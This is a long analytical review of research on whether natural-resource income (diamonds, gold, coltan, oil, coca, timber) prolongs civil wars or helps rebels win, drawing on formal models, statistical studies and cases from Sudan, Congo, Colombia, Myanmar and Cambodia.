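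Under a strict balance argument, such a price rise would not affect the war's length. Under the survival argument, it would prolong the war, because both sides can now replace their losses more easily. The events of 2025 fit the survival argument better. The army drove the RSF out of Khartoum, the capital, in March, and the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, in October. Neither side collapsed after its defeat. But both also had foreign support, so their resilience cannot be attributed to gold alone.

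### Promises that a strong government would break

Uncertainty about who is stronger can explain why a war starts, but it does not explain well why a war continues after fifteen years with little change. By then, as Fearon argues about Sri Lanka, each side has a good idea of what the other can do. If neither expects to win soon, they should be able to divide control of the disputed region in a way that leaves both better off than fighting.

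Fearon's explanation for why they often fail is a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is strong again. For a rebellion in an outlying region, the argument goes like this:

1. A shock, such as an economic crisis, the loss of foreign aid or the death of a dictator, weakens the government for a time. The rebels now have a chance to fight.
2. The government would rather share control of the region than fight a long war, so it is willing to offer autonomy.
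3. Both sides know that the weakness is temporary. Once the government recovers, it can take the region back.
4. The rebels can threaten to fight again the next time the government is weak. But if that is likely to be many years away, the threat will not stop the government from breaking the deal.
5. The rebels expect this, so they reject the offer and fight while they have the chance.

Rebels who live well on income from contraband during a war will demand a larger share of the region's wealth before they accept peace. But the larger the share the government gives up, the more it will gain by breaking its promise later. The rebels know this, so they may find a generous offer no more believable than a small one.

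Fearon's model makes the argument precise. Full control of the region is worth 1 a year, $k_R$ is what the rebels earn during the war minus what the fighting costs them, and $\delta$ is the value today of a unit of income next year. If the rebels expect to get nothing in peacetime, they will keep fighting as long as:

$$k_R \ge -\frac{r\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The fraction is the yearly chance of victory multiplied by the value of victory. With $r = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.9$ it equals 0.45, so the rebels will fight even if the war costs them 45 per cent of the region's value each year. If they have no chance of winning, they will fight only if their income from the war at least covers its cost.

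When both sides are willing to fight, a lasting peace is impossible if:

$$\delta V_G + V_R > \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

Here $V_R$ is what the rebels can expect if they fight now, and $V_G$ is what the government can expect in future years if it seizes everything now, even though doing so will lead to another rebellion when the government is next weak. The right-hand side is the region's value over all future years. When the inequality holds, no division of the region can both satisfy the rebels and give the government enough reason to keep its word.

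A small amount of income can tip the result. Keep the yearly chances of 0.05 and 0.20, let $\delta$ be 0.9, and suppose that the government is weak in one peacetime year out of fifty and neither gains nor loses money during a war. If the rebels also break even, the left-hand side is 9.8 and the right-hand side is 10, so a lasting deal is possible. If the rebels instead make a wartime profit worth a tenth of the region, the left-hand side rises to 10.2 and no deal can last. The rebels' chance of winning is the same in both cases. (These figures are a calculation from Fearon's formulas, not an estimate for a real war.)

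The war in Kachin State in northern Myanmar has a similar history. The Kachin Independence Army (KIA), which fights for autonomy, signed a ceasefire with the government in 1994. In the following years the government took control of the jade mines at Hpakant and granted concessions to companies, which deprived the KIA of much of its income. Fighting resumed in 2011, after the government demanded that the KIA's soldiers serve under the army's command. Jade was only one of several disputes, but Kachin leaders had good reason to doubt that another ceasefire would protect their share of the region's wealth.

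*Civil War Termination* (2013) explains that rebels who disband lose the means to punish a government that breaks its word, so they often have to fight for "all or nothing". States at war with each other have this problem to a lesser degree because they keep their armies after making peace. Fearon asks why a peace agreement has to disarm the rebels at all, since they could keep their guns and agree not to use them. He also notes that governments worry that the other side won't keep its commitments. For example, radicals may take over an autonomous region and demand full independence.

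In the model, income affects only whether a lasting deal exists, so the model does not directly explain why contraband wars are long. If no such deal exists, the average length of a war is $1/(r+g)$, whatever the rebels earn. To connect income with length, Fearon assumes that unexpected events sometimes make a deal possible during a war, and that this is more likely when the two sides' minimum demands are close together. This assumption is plausible, but it is not part of the model.

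Fearon also built the model to explain patterns he had already found in the data, and he calls the argument a conjecture. The model most clearly predicts that resource-funded wars should end in agreements less often than other wars, but Conrad and colleagues found no significant relationship of that kind in their small sample. The model better explains why Britain and France gave up most of their colonies without a war, which has little to do with rebel income. They gained too little from those colonies to justify fighting. Colonial powers fought mainly to keep territories such as French Algeria and Portuguese Angola, where settlers or economic interests gave them strong reasons to stay.

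The commitment argument also conflicts with the idea that strong rebels get settlements. Cunningham and colleagues argue that governments make concessions to rebels who can hurt them. In Fearon's model, a better chance of outright victory makes a lasting deal less likely, because the rebels demand more and the government will be more tempted to take back what it concedes. Both could be partly right if strong rebels get more offers but trust fewer of them.

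### When the rebels would break the contract

Rebels can also gain by breaking promises, including promises that the government made to a mining company. In *War and Natural Resource Exploitation*, van der Ploeg and Rohner (2010) analyse this problem with a model that has two periods. The government chooses how to exploit a deposit, and at the end of the first period the rebels fight to replace it. The government stays in power with probability:

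$$p = \frac{q f_G}{q f_G + f_R}$$

Here $f_G$ and $f_R$ measure how hard the government and the rebels fight, and $q$ is the quality of the government's army compared with the rebels'. If both sides fight equally hard with armies of the same quality, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

Suppose the government can earn $100 million from a deposit if it mines evenly over the two periods. It could also mine everything in the first period, but the haste would waste $20 million. Or it could sell a licence to a company that invests $30 million now and extracts $150 million of ore in the second period. These invented figures lead to very different stakes in the fighting:

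| Method of extraction | What a surviving government gets from the mine later | What victorious rebels get |
|---|---|---|
| Even mining by the government | $50 million | $50 million |
| Rapid mining by the government | Nothing | Nothing |
| Licence to a company | Nothing beyond the fee it already has | $150 million, if they tear up the contract |

The company is the most efficient producer, but if rebels can break its contract, private extraction gives them much more to fight for than the government has, so they fight harder. The company can foresee this. If it thinks the government has an 80 per cent chance of survival, it can expect $120 million of revenue and will pay at most $90 million for the licence. If the chance is 60 per cent, it will pay at most $60 million. Rapid mining can then make sense for a government, despite the waste, because it leaves nothing for rebels to capture.

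The direct evidence for the model is thin. Van der Ploeg and Rohner report that countries with higher licence fees, more oil production or larger reserves spend a larger share of their income on the military, but the correlations are weak (between 0.12 and 0.27) and they present them only as suggestive. Their argument also applies better to deep mines and oilfields than to river diamonds, which need little investment. Still, the model helps separate two effects of resources that studies often combine. A mine that rebels can seize only by taking power gives them a reason to win, but income they are already collecting may not give them that reason.

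### When war pays better than peace

Rebels and governments whose wartime income exceeds their costs have a reason to keep fighting even if they cannot win. In Fearon's model, if both sides profit from the war, they can continue it indefinitely even if neither has a chance of victory.

Profit alone does not explain why the two sides prefer war to peace, however. Imagine a region that would yield $100 million a year in peacetime. During the war, the rebels clear $30 million and the army $20 million, and the fighting destroys the rest. If a settlement gave the rebels $55 million and the government $45 million, both would be richer. Fearon assumes that such a division always exists, so in his model even profitable wars continue only because the two sides cannot trust each other.

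The assumption that the two sides can divide the income from a resource after the war is doubtful for drugs. A peace agreement may require the rebels to give up the cocaine trade, which would end the income the two sides might have divided. Such rebels could be better off at war than under any deal the government can offer. The assumption is safer for diamonds and timber, which people can sell legally once the war is over.

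A different theory holds that rebels lose interest in fighting once they are rich enough. Inkstick Media's *Rebel Reliance* describes a study by Bryce Reeder and colleagues that divides a rebel group's finances into three phases. In the first, the rebels are poor and vulnerable, and they avoid battle. In the second, they have a steady income and become bolder, attacking the government. In the third, which they reach if their resources become productive enough, they focus on profit and fight less.

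Inkstick Media suggests that rebels who live well may be open to a political settlement, whereas in Fearon's model they are the hardest to satisfy. This theory also fits poorly with the finding that resource-funded groups are less likely to fade out. Perhaps few groups become rich enough to reach the theory's last phase, or rich groups still fight enough to protect their business.

Enemies can also profit from the same business while at war. In Angola, UNITA rebels and army officers reportedly had a "gentlemen's agreement" to mine diamonds on opposite banks of a river in the Cuango Valley. In Aceh, Indonesia, soldiers charged multinational companies for protection while rebels took a monthly share of the companies' employees' salaries. Ross found long periods in Sierra Leone, Liberia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Cambodia when the main parties more or less stopped fighting and traded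 instead.

Hinkkainen Elliott and Kreutz tried to explain why the same enemies sometimes share a resource and sometimes fight over it. Heavy fighting drives away workers and reduces production, which harms both sides' income. If both sides expect a long war, they will want to protect that income, so they will fight elsewhere. If they expect the war to end soon, a temporary loss of production matters less than who holds the mines at the end, because the side that holds them will be in a stronger position in negotiations and may earn revenue from them after the war.

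To test this, they divided Africa into squares of roughly 55 by 55 kilometres and recorded the locations of battles in civil wars between 1989 and 2008. Nobody can observe what commanders expect, so they used peace talks as a sign that the two sides thought the end was near. They found less fighting in resource-rich areas when there were no talks, and violence concentrated there during talks. They looked at changes from month to month and year to year.

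Peace talks are a rough measure of whether the two sides expect an early end to the war. In the data, the conflict ended in 44 per cent of conflict-years with talks, compared with 31 per cent of those without. Talks therefore make an ending more likely, but the war still continued more than half the time. Talks were also more common in long and deadly wars, which may differ in where the fighting takes place. And the two sides may expect an early end for other reasons, such as the approaching defeat of one of them.

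Myanmar has examples of both sharing and fighting over resources. Drug traffickers there have paid off guerrillas, warlords and government officials to stay in business. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2021 that both the army and ethnic armed groups, including the Kachin Independence Army (KIA), were profiting from jade. Companies at Hpakant often had to pay both sides to operate. The jade trade therefore funded two armies at war with each other, and neither could easily drive the other out without closing the mines.

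The Myanmar army's seizure of power in 2021 led to a much larger war, in which the Kachin Independence Army (KIA) and its allies made rapid gains. In October 2024 the KIA captured Pangwa, a centre of rare-earth mining near the Chinese border, from a militia allied with the army. It later let exports to China resume and taxed them. The KIA fought for sole control of the mining instead of sharing the business, although no serious peace talks were under way. This fits the broader theory if the KIA's leaders believed they were winning, but it would be evidence against the theory in a test based on peace talks.

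Collusion can explain the third row of the table at the start of this section better than survival can. If the army and the rebels leave each other's mines alone, each side becomes less likely to defeat the other. The war lasts longer, but the rebels don't necessarily become more likely to win eventually.

### Commanders with their own income

All of these arguments assume that the members of a rebel group want the same things, but the people who collect the money may want different things from the people who negotiate. A commander who sells diamonds from his own stretch of river may earn more than he would in a peacetime army. He could then lose from a settlement that benefits the movement as a whole, because the gains would go to others.

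Suppose a movement has a single leader, and the chance that this leader would accept a certain agreement is 80 per cent. If the movement instead has five regional commanders, each with enough income to keep the war going alone, all five have to accept. If each has the same 80 per cent chance of accepting and they decide independently, the chance that all five accept is only 33 per cent ($0.8^5$). Commanders influence one another, so the real figure could be higher or lower. But when many commanders have their own income, this can prevent peace even if none of them strongly opposes it.

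Peace talks can make the problem worse. Hinkkainen Elliott and Kreutz point out that individual commanders may see the last months of a war as their final chance to loot, or as the time to secure a mine they can keep running as a criminal business afterwards. Cooperation with the enemy can also divide a side. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, regional strongmen did business with some members of the ruling clique while fighting others on a different front.

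Money may also change who joins. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), Jeremy Weinstein argued that rich movements attract recruits who want immediate rewards, while poor ones have to rely on people who believe in the cause and will wait for a payoff. He compared the Shining Path, a Maoist movement in Peru, with its branch in the coca-growing Upper Huallaga valley. The branch had drug money and was less disciplined. The comparison is useful because the ideology and the enemy were the same, though the valley differed from the rest of Peru in other ways.

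A divided rebel movement is less likely to win, because taking a capital requires commanders to leave their mines and fight together. It may also be harder to destroy, because the death of one leader does not stop the others from earning and fighting. Both the rebels and the government would then be less likely to win, as they are when they collude.

If fragmentation is what stops resource-funded rebels from winning, groups that collect their income centrally should win more often than groups whose commanders sell for themselves, even when both depend on the same mineral. To test this, researchers would need to know who inside a group receives the money, but most datasets record only whether the group earns any. They can still compare how groups collect it. In Sierra Leone, the RUF's senior leaders tried to keep control of the diamond trade by hiding it from most of the movement. In eastern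 Congo, M23 has coltan traders pay its fees at a bank, which makes it harder for a checkpoint commander to keep the money.

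## What happens when rebel income rises or is cut

Changes in rebel income that come from outside the war are better evidence of whether money prolongs wars than comparisons between rich and poor rebel groups. Such comparisons cannot settle the question, because groups that find an income may also have better leaders or safer refuges. An outside change might be a doubling of the gold price due to demand in Asia, or a US law that deters companies from buying Congolese tin. If violence then changes in areas that produce the mineral but not elsewhere, the change in income is a likely cause.

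Researchers usually study such events with difference-in-differences. Suppose gold districts have ten attacks in the year before a price rise and sixteen in the year after, while similar districts without gold go from ten to twelve. Researchers assume that attacks in the gold districts would also have risen by two without the price rise, so they estimate that it caused four of the six extra attacks. The method fails if something else affects the gold districts at the same time, or if fighters move between the two kinds of district.

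Most of these studies count violent events in a place and do not measure how long a war lasts or who wins. In one exception, *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that rising export prices did not start new conflicts and were weakly associated with shorter, less deadly wars. This is hard to reconcile with Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom's finding that wars were more likely to end when prices fell, but neither result separates the effect of rebel income from that of government income.

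### Mines and mineral prices in Africa

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, divided Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and recorded violent events and active mines in each one from 1997 to 2010. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

$$\text{conflict}_{kt} = \alpha\,(M_k \times \ln p_{kt}) + F_k + F_{it} + \varepsilon_{kt}$$

Here $\text{conflict}_{kt}$ is 1 if square $k$ had any violence in year $t$, $M_k$ is 1 if it has a mine, and $p_{kt}$ is the world price of the main mineral there. The term $F_k$ controls for permanent features of the square, such as remoteness, and $F_{it}$ controls for anything that affects all of country $i$ in that year, such as an election. The error term is $\varepsilon_{kt}$. The coefficient $\alpha$ therefore measures whether violence becomes more likely in mining squares, relative to the rest of their country, when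 the price of their mineral rises.

Among squares where mining neither started nor stopped, $\alpha$ was 0.072. A price rise of one standard deviation was 0.78 on the logarithmic scale, or slightly more than a doubling. This increased the risk of violence by 0.072 × 0.78, or 5.6 percentage points, from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent.

Much of this violence was not combat. The coefficient was 0.016 for battles, 0.040 for violence against civilians and 0.044 for riots and protests. The effect on battles disappeared when Berman and colleagues counted every square that had an active mine at any time in the period. Their estimate that rising prices explain 14 to 24 per cent of violence is an average across countries with mines, some of which had very little violence. For the continent as a whole, the share was 3.5 to 7.7 per cent, because price rises had little effect in Angola and the Democratic Republic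 of Congo, where much of the violence took place.

The study also provides only indirect evidence about lootable resources. Its database covers mainly large mines run by companies or governments. The main analysis leaves out diamonds and coltan because their price data are poor, though adding them changed little. Rebels can extort money from a large mine even if they cannot run it. Berman and colleagues found that higher prices brought more violence around foreign-owned mines, but found no clear effect around domestic ones. This may be because foreign companies are more willing to pay rebels or because the army protects those companies less. Global Witness accused one Chinese company of giving militias money and rifles for access to river gold in eastern Congo.

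Berman and colleagues then asked whether rebels who capture a mine go on to fight elsewhere. They estimated the chance that a group would start violence in a square that had been free of its violence the year before. A victory in a mining area raised this chance by four percentage points in the following year, while a victory in an area without mines made no difference. Because the average group could operate in 335 squares, the increase implies about 13 extra violent events, compared with a yearly average of 3.8. Berman and colleagues describe this as a tripling, although the extra events alone are about three and a half times the average. They call the calculation very rough, and it depends on only 54 events.

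Groups that capture mines may spread afterwards because they were already growing stronger, rather than because of income from the mines. If so, they should also spread after battles in mining areas that do not change who holds the territory. They did, but the effect was only a fifth as large as after capturing a mine. This counts against the rival explanation without ruling it out, because capturing a mine may take a stronger group than capturing a village. In a separate test, rebels fought more outside their ethnic homeland when the price of the homeland's minerals rose, but this result lost statistical significance with stricter controls.

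If mines do pay for wider campaigns, rebels can use the money to attack as well as to hide, which should increase their power to target government forces. But a group that raids more districts may still be no closer to taking the capital.

### Oil and coffee in Colombia

A price rise gives armed groups more to seize, but it can also raise wages and so keep people out of those groups. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, call these the rapacity effect and the opportunity cost effect. They use a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which workers choose between legal jobs and violent theft. People join the thieves until both choices pay the same:

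$$\frac{S}{L_S}\left[rK + w(L-L_S)\right] = (1-S)\,w$$

Consider a model in which some workers become thieves and together steal a share of all income. In the model, the average thief's takings equal what a legal worker keeps after theft. Dividing both amounts by the legal wage $w$ shows that the number of thieves depends on prices only through the ratio $r/w$, where $r$ is the return to capital. An oil boom raises this ratio because oil needs much equipment and few workers, so more people turn to violence. A coffee boom lowers the ratio, so fewer people turn to violence.

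Dube and Vargas studied conflict in about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, the fall led to 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 8 per cent more clashes than in places without coffee. Wages also fell in coffee-growing municipalities. These estimates come from an earlier version of the paper. The version published in 2013 gives larger effects, between 14 and 31 per cent according to Berman and colleagues.

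Oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005. Paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and by an extra 27 per cent where pipelines ran. Local governments' revenue from natural resources also rose, giving armed groups more to steal. Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed that of oil.

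Dube and Vargas considered three other explanations:

- Coffee farmers may have switched to coca, which then attracted violence. Satellite images showed no additional coca planting in the coffee region.
- The government may have relaxed its efforts in these areas, but its own attacks increased after both price shocks.
- The state may have hired paramilitaries to protect the oil. This does not fit the rise in massacres and in attacks on infrastructure.

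The oil result concerns paramilitaries, who often worked with the army against the guerrillas. It is good evidence that armed groups are drawn to money, but it does not show that oil money helped the guerrillas, and the price rise may have strengthened their enemies.

### Forty-six natural experiments together

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, collected 46 studies of changes in world prices and combined 88 of their estimates. Across all commodities, prices had no average effect on conflict. When they separated the commodities, higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people dig by hand increased it:

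| Commodity | Effect of a price rise (in standard deviations) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | −0.021 | 45 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | 13 |
| Hand-dug minerals | +0.004 | 16 |
| Commercially mined minerals | 0.000 | 4 |

These numbers look tiny because their scale is hard to interpret. Blair and colleagues calculate that, by the farm estimate, the near-tripling of coffee prices in the 1990s would have cut attacks in coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent. The estimate for hand-dug minerals, the closest to lootable resources, is only a fifth as large. It also falls just short of statistical significance in a model that allows the true effect to differ between studies ($p = 0.07$).

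Hand-dug diamonds and gold are easy to loot, but digging for them also employs many people who might otherwise fight. A policy that stops the digging therefore takes away both rebels' money and possible recruits' work. These effects could nearly cancel out, so the net effect on fighting could be small even if each is large.

### The conflict minerals rule in Congo

In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. Section 1502 requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether certain minerals in their products funded armed groups in or around Congo. It covers gold and the "3T" minerals: tin, tantalum and tungsten.

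After the US passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, many companies stopped buying minerals from eastern Congo because this was easier than tracing their supplies. The law did not ban these purchases, and companies did not have to file reports until 2014. A Malaysian smelting company that had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin left the market. Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, reports that the law put between tens of thousands and two million miners out of work. The range is wide because little was known about the workforce.

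Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, compared areas that the policy affected with other parts of eastern Congo from 2004 to 2012. According to a later study's summary of their results, the chance of looting rose by at least 143 per cent, and battles shifted towards gold mines. The policy did little to stop the gold trade because gold is much easier to smuggle than the 3T minerals.

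Parker and Vadheim explain the looting with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a stationary bandit, who robs the same people year after year and so has a reason not to ruin them. To use invented figures, suppose a militia can either tax a tin mine for $10,000 a month or loot $50,000 from the nearby village and drive everyone away. Taxing earns more if the militia expects to hold the mine for more than five months. If a boycott cuts the tax to $2,000 a month, the militia must expect to stay for more than 25 months for taxing to earn more. Cutting a group's income can therefore make it more violent without making it weaker in the short run.

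Parker and Vadheim's list of 659 mines may have favoured accessible sites. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, used a list of 2,282 mines and extended the period to 2015. In territories with the average number of gold mines, battles became 44 per cent more common, looting 51 per cent and violence against civilians 28 per cent. They also cite UN reports that some armed groups turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil. Stoop and colleagues found that miners as well as armed groups had moved to the gold areas, so the risk to each person near 3T mines may not have fallen even where total looting did.

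Other events make it hard to isolate the effect of the US law. Congo's president banned hand mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, which may have caused some of the early violence. Violence caused by the ban would still be evidence about the effect of lost mining income, but not about the US law. M23's first rebellion, which broke out inside the affected area in 2012, could explain a general rise in violence there, but it does not easily explain why the rise was concentrated around gold.

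*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) is the newest evaluation and uses data up to 2022. It finds that the law did not reduce violence, that it spread conflict across territories with gold mines, and that it had no measurable effect in territories with 3T mines. An earlier study by Baik and colleagues, with data up to 2019, found more violence around gold but less around the 3T minerals, which would have made the policy a partial success.

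The disagreement is partly about when the policy began. Baik and colleagues date it from 2014, when companies had to file reports, while Rockmore and colleagues date it from 2010, when buyers started to leave. If the policy began in 2010, Baik and colleagues' data, which start that year, cover almost no time before it, too little to measure its effect. Buyers reacted long before 2014, so the earlier date is more convincing.

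Better reporting can also make violence appear to rise. A monitoring project called the Kivu Security Tracker began work in 2017, and by 2018 it was the only source for 38 per cent of the violent events recorded in eastern Congo. Rockmore and colleagues reduce this problem by recording whether a territory had any violence in a month instead of counting events. They cannot avoid another problem, which is that some comparison areas have wars of their own. The militia CODECO, which contributed to the rise in violence after 2017, is based in Djugu, a gold-mining territory outside the area they count as affected by the law. Violence there makes the law look less harmful than it may have been.

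These studies agree that the rule did not bring peace. RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025) quotes the US Government Accountability Office's 2024 judgement that "peace and security have not improved with the SEC disclosure rule". None of the studies measured armed groups' incomes, so they cannot show how much money the groups lost. The Kivu Security Tracker counted about 120 armed groups in eastern Congo in 2020, so rebels there could still afford to fight after losing buyers for some minerals.

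### Diamond certificates

The Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, cannot have ended the "blood diamond" wars that inspired it, though it is often cited as a success because those wars are over. The scheme began in January 2003. Sierra Leone's war had ended a year earlier, and UNITA had stopped fighting in Angola in April 2002 after years of separate UN sanctions. Liberia's war did end in 2003, but by then rebels were besieging the capital and President Taylor was under strong foreign pressure to leave. Certification may have made it harder for later groups to fund a war with diamonds, as the RUF did in Sierra Leone.

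The Central African Republic is a better test of the Kimberley Process because its war began after the scheme did. A rebel coalition called Séléka took power in March 2013, and two months later the Kimberley Process suspended the country's diamond exports. UN investigators estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats worth $24 million since then. This was roughly 100,000 carats a year, compared with official exports of about 370,000 carats in 2012. The suspension may have reduced the trade, but fighting also drove away diggers and dealers. Armed groups kept taxing the remaining trade and also earned money from gold, cattle and road tolls.

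Berman and colleagues report some evidence that international transparency and traceability schemes reduced the risk of conflict around African mines. Their data end in 2010, the year Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, so this result does not contradict the later findings from Congo. Certification may work better when honest producers can still sell legally, whereas the US rule initially drove buyers away.

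### Coca and the FARC

The FARC's drug income grew partly because in the mid-1990s Peru began forcing down planes that carried coca paste to Colombia. Colombian traffickers replaced the lost supply with coca grown at home. In a 2008 study, Joshua Angrist and Adriana Kugler used this shift as a natural experiment and found that violent deaths rose more in Colombia's coca-growing departments than elsewhere. Dube and Vargas confirmed the link between coca and war deaths at the municipal level. An estimate cited in this research puts the combined income of Colombia's guerrillas at $800 million in 1996.

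Colombia and the United States began a large campaign against coca in 2000, with planes spraying herbicide on the crop. According to UN surveys, cultivation fell from 163,000 hectares in 2000 to 48,000 in 2013. Spraying probably explains little of this decline. In a dispute with Ecuador, Colombia agreed to stop spraying within ten kilometres of their border. Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo compared land on either side of that limit and estimated that spraying one hectare reduced cultivation by only 0.02 to 0.03 hectares.

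From about 2007 the government put more effort into seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories. The army was also regaining territory at the time, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the seizures and the fighting.

The FARC weakened, shrinking from between 16,000 and 20,000 fighters at its height to probably fewer than 10,000 when peace talks began in 2012. It also moved further into extortion and illegal gold mining. Military pressure explains the decline at least as well as lost drug money does. Air strikes and raids killed several of the FARC's top leaders between 2008 and 2011, including its commander, Alfonso Cano.

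The FARC signed the peace agreement while coca, its main source of income, was recovering, which counts against the idea that a shortage of money forced it to sign. Coca cultivation tripled between 2013 and 2016, the year of the agreement, and the government stopped aerial spraying in 2015. Farmers may have planted more because a draft agreement in 2014 promised help to growers who gave up coca. The FARC also accepted seats in Congress and reduced sentences, which a movement interested only in drug profits would have had little reason to want.

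Colombia's peace agreement ended the FARC as a national army but did not remove the coca income that had supported it. Dissident FARC units, the ELN and criminal organisations took over the trade and competed for the coca areas. By 2023, coca cultivation had reached 253,000 hectares.

### The Khmer Rouge after Thailand closed the border

The Khmer Rouge is the best example of a rebel group that collapsed after losing resource income. It ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, then fought from bases near Thailand with Chinese support. China ended its military aid after the 1991 Paris peace agreement, but the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm and paid for its war with timber and with rubies and sapphires from Pailin.

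Cambodia's interim council banned log exports from the end of 1992, with the support of the UN Security Council, but the ban did little at first because Thai companies kept buying and parts of the Thai army protected the trade. In early 1995 the campaigning group Global Witness sent investigators posing as timber traders to the border. It estimated that the Khmer Rouge was earning $10 million to $20 million a month from logs, though nobody could check this figure. Thailand closed the border to the timber in May 1995, after the United States had threatened to withhold aid from countries that helped the Khmer Rouge.

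The closure hurt the Khmer Rouge because it held no port and had few other ways to sell logs. Congolese militias that lost buyers for tin could switch to gold, which a courier can carry across any border. The Khmer Rouge still had gems, but no new foreign sponsor replaced China, and the government held most of the country.

In August 1996 Ieng Sary, one of the founders of the Khmer Rouge, broke away with several thousand fighters around Pailin and Phnom Malai, the richest part of its territory. Lost timber income is only one possible reason for the split. Thousands of fighters had already accepted government amnesties before the Thai border closed, and Pol Pot's faction had angered local commanders by trying to take away their private property and trade. The closure may have worsened that quarrel, since the leaders had less money to share and more reason to seize what the commanders had.

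The government won over Ieng Sary's men by pardoning him and letting his followers keep running Pailin, including its gem and timber business, rather than by starving them into surrender. His commanders could therefore stop fighting without losing their income. The factions that kept fighting lost Pailin's fighters and revenue. They turned on one another in 1997, and the army captured their last important commander, Ta Mok, in March 1999, nearly four years after Thailand closed the border.

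## Do resource-funded rebels win?

In *Natural Resources, Conflict, and Conflict Resolution* (2005), Macartan Humphreys found that civil wars in countries producing more diamonds or oil were shorter than others and more likely to end in a military victory. This is the best statistical evidence that resource wealth makes wars decisive, but it does not show that the wealth helps rebels, because the winner may be the government.

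### Shorter wars and more victories

Humphreys used 794 yearly observations of civil wars. In any year a war could continue, end in a military victory or end in a negotiated settlement. Leaving out the control variables, a model with three outcomes of this kind has two equations:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{victory})}{P(\text{continues})}=a_1+b_1x \qquad\quad \ln\frac{P(\text{settlement})}{P(\text{continues})}=a_2+b_2x$$

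Here $x$ is the country's production of diamonds or oil. If $b_1$ is positive, more production makes victory more likely relative to another year of war. Humphreys found a positive $b_1$ for both diamonds and oil, but no effect of either on negotiated endings.

One effect can produce both of his results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each year a war has a 10 per cent chance of ending in victory, the same chance of ending in a settlement, and an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Such wars last five years on average, and half end in victory. If oil production doubles the odds of victory relative to continuing, the chances of victory, settlement and continuing become about 18, 9 and 73 per cent. The average length falls to 3.7 years, and two-thirds of the wars end in victory.

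Humphreys suggests that outsiders speed up these victories, because a foreign government or company that wants the oil to keep flowing has a reason to help one side win quickly. That side could be the government or the rebels. He also suggests that rebels funded by diamonds lose because their groups break easily under military pressure, which would fit Weinstein's claim that wealth attracts opportunistic recruits.

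The data cannot show which explanation is correct, because Humphreys measured national production rather than rebel income and did not separate rebel victories from government victories. Much of the wealth he measured may have gone to governments, so his finding is compatible with Fearon's finding that contraband-funded wars tend to be long.

Balcells and Kalyvas analyzed government and rebel victories separately. In their main dataset, the odds of a government victory were about five times as high in oil-exporting countries as elsewhere (a coefficient of 1.66, with a standard error of 0.77). The estimate for rebel victories was negative but far from significant (−0.50, with a standard error of 0.75). This suggests that governments win many of the extra victories in oil-exporting countries. But the evidence is fragile, because the link between oil and government victory was much smaller and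 not significant in their second dataset. They did not test diamonds.

### What successful rebels have

Cunningham and colleagues' findings imply that money should help rebels win if it makes them about as strong as the army. Most rebel groups start out so much weaker that even a large income may not be enough to match it.

*How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, a working paper by Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015), estimates how many fighters each rebel group had in each year of its war instead of giving each group a single rating. The data cover 247 groups between 1975 and 2014, with 1,928 yearly observations. The paper also rates each group's shelter inside the country from 0 to 2. A group constantly on the move to avoid the army scores 0, one whose bases are under attack scores 1, and one whose bases are largely unchallenged scores 2.

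Secure shelter reduced rebels' chance of defeat, but it brought success only when they also had a large force. This finding, based on yearly data, resembles the distinction between power to resist and power to target. The study counts an outcome as favourable if the rebels overthrow the government, win concessions in an agreement or keep territory that the government stops contesting. Even by this generous standard, highly favourable outcomes were very rare.

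Aronson and colleagues report that these results hold when the model also includes lootable resources, defined as gems, diamonds and drugs. Resources can still matter, because the study's theory is that diamonds help rebels by paying for fighters and safe bases. A model that compares groups with the same number of fighters and equally safe bases therefore leaves out most of the benefit that diamonds would bring. The result shows that rebel strength matters whatever its source, but it leaves open how often resource money produces that strength.

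Among insurgencies that lasted at least a year, longer ones did not end more favourably for the rebels. Balcells and Kalyvas similarly found that a war's length was almost unrelated to rebel victory, although government victories became less likely and draws more likely as wars went on. These findings count against the old guerrilla belief that time favours insurgents, but they do not rule out the survival argument. If each side's yearly chance of victory stays constant, long and short wars will end in rebel victory equally often, even though a group that survives longer has more chances to win.

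The type of warfare is more strongly related to who wins than resource funding is. In the main dataset used by Balcells and Kalyvas, rebels won 11 per cent of irregular wars and governments won 66 per cent. In conventional wars, where both sides have heavy weapons and fight along clear fronts, rebels won about 40 per cent and governments 38 per cent. Once the model accounted for other differences, the odds of rebel victory were about four times as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones. In the second dataset, the difference in rebel victories was not statistically significant, but governments still won conventional wars less often than irregular ones.

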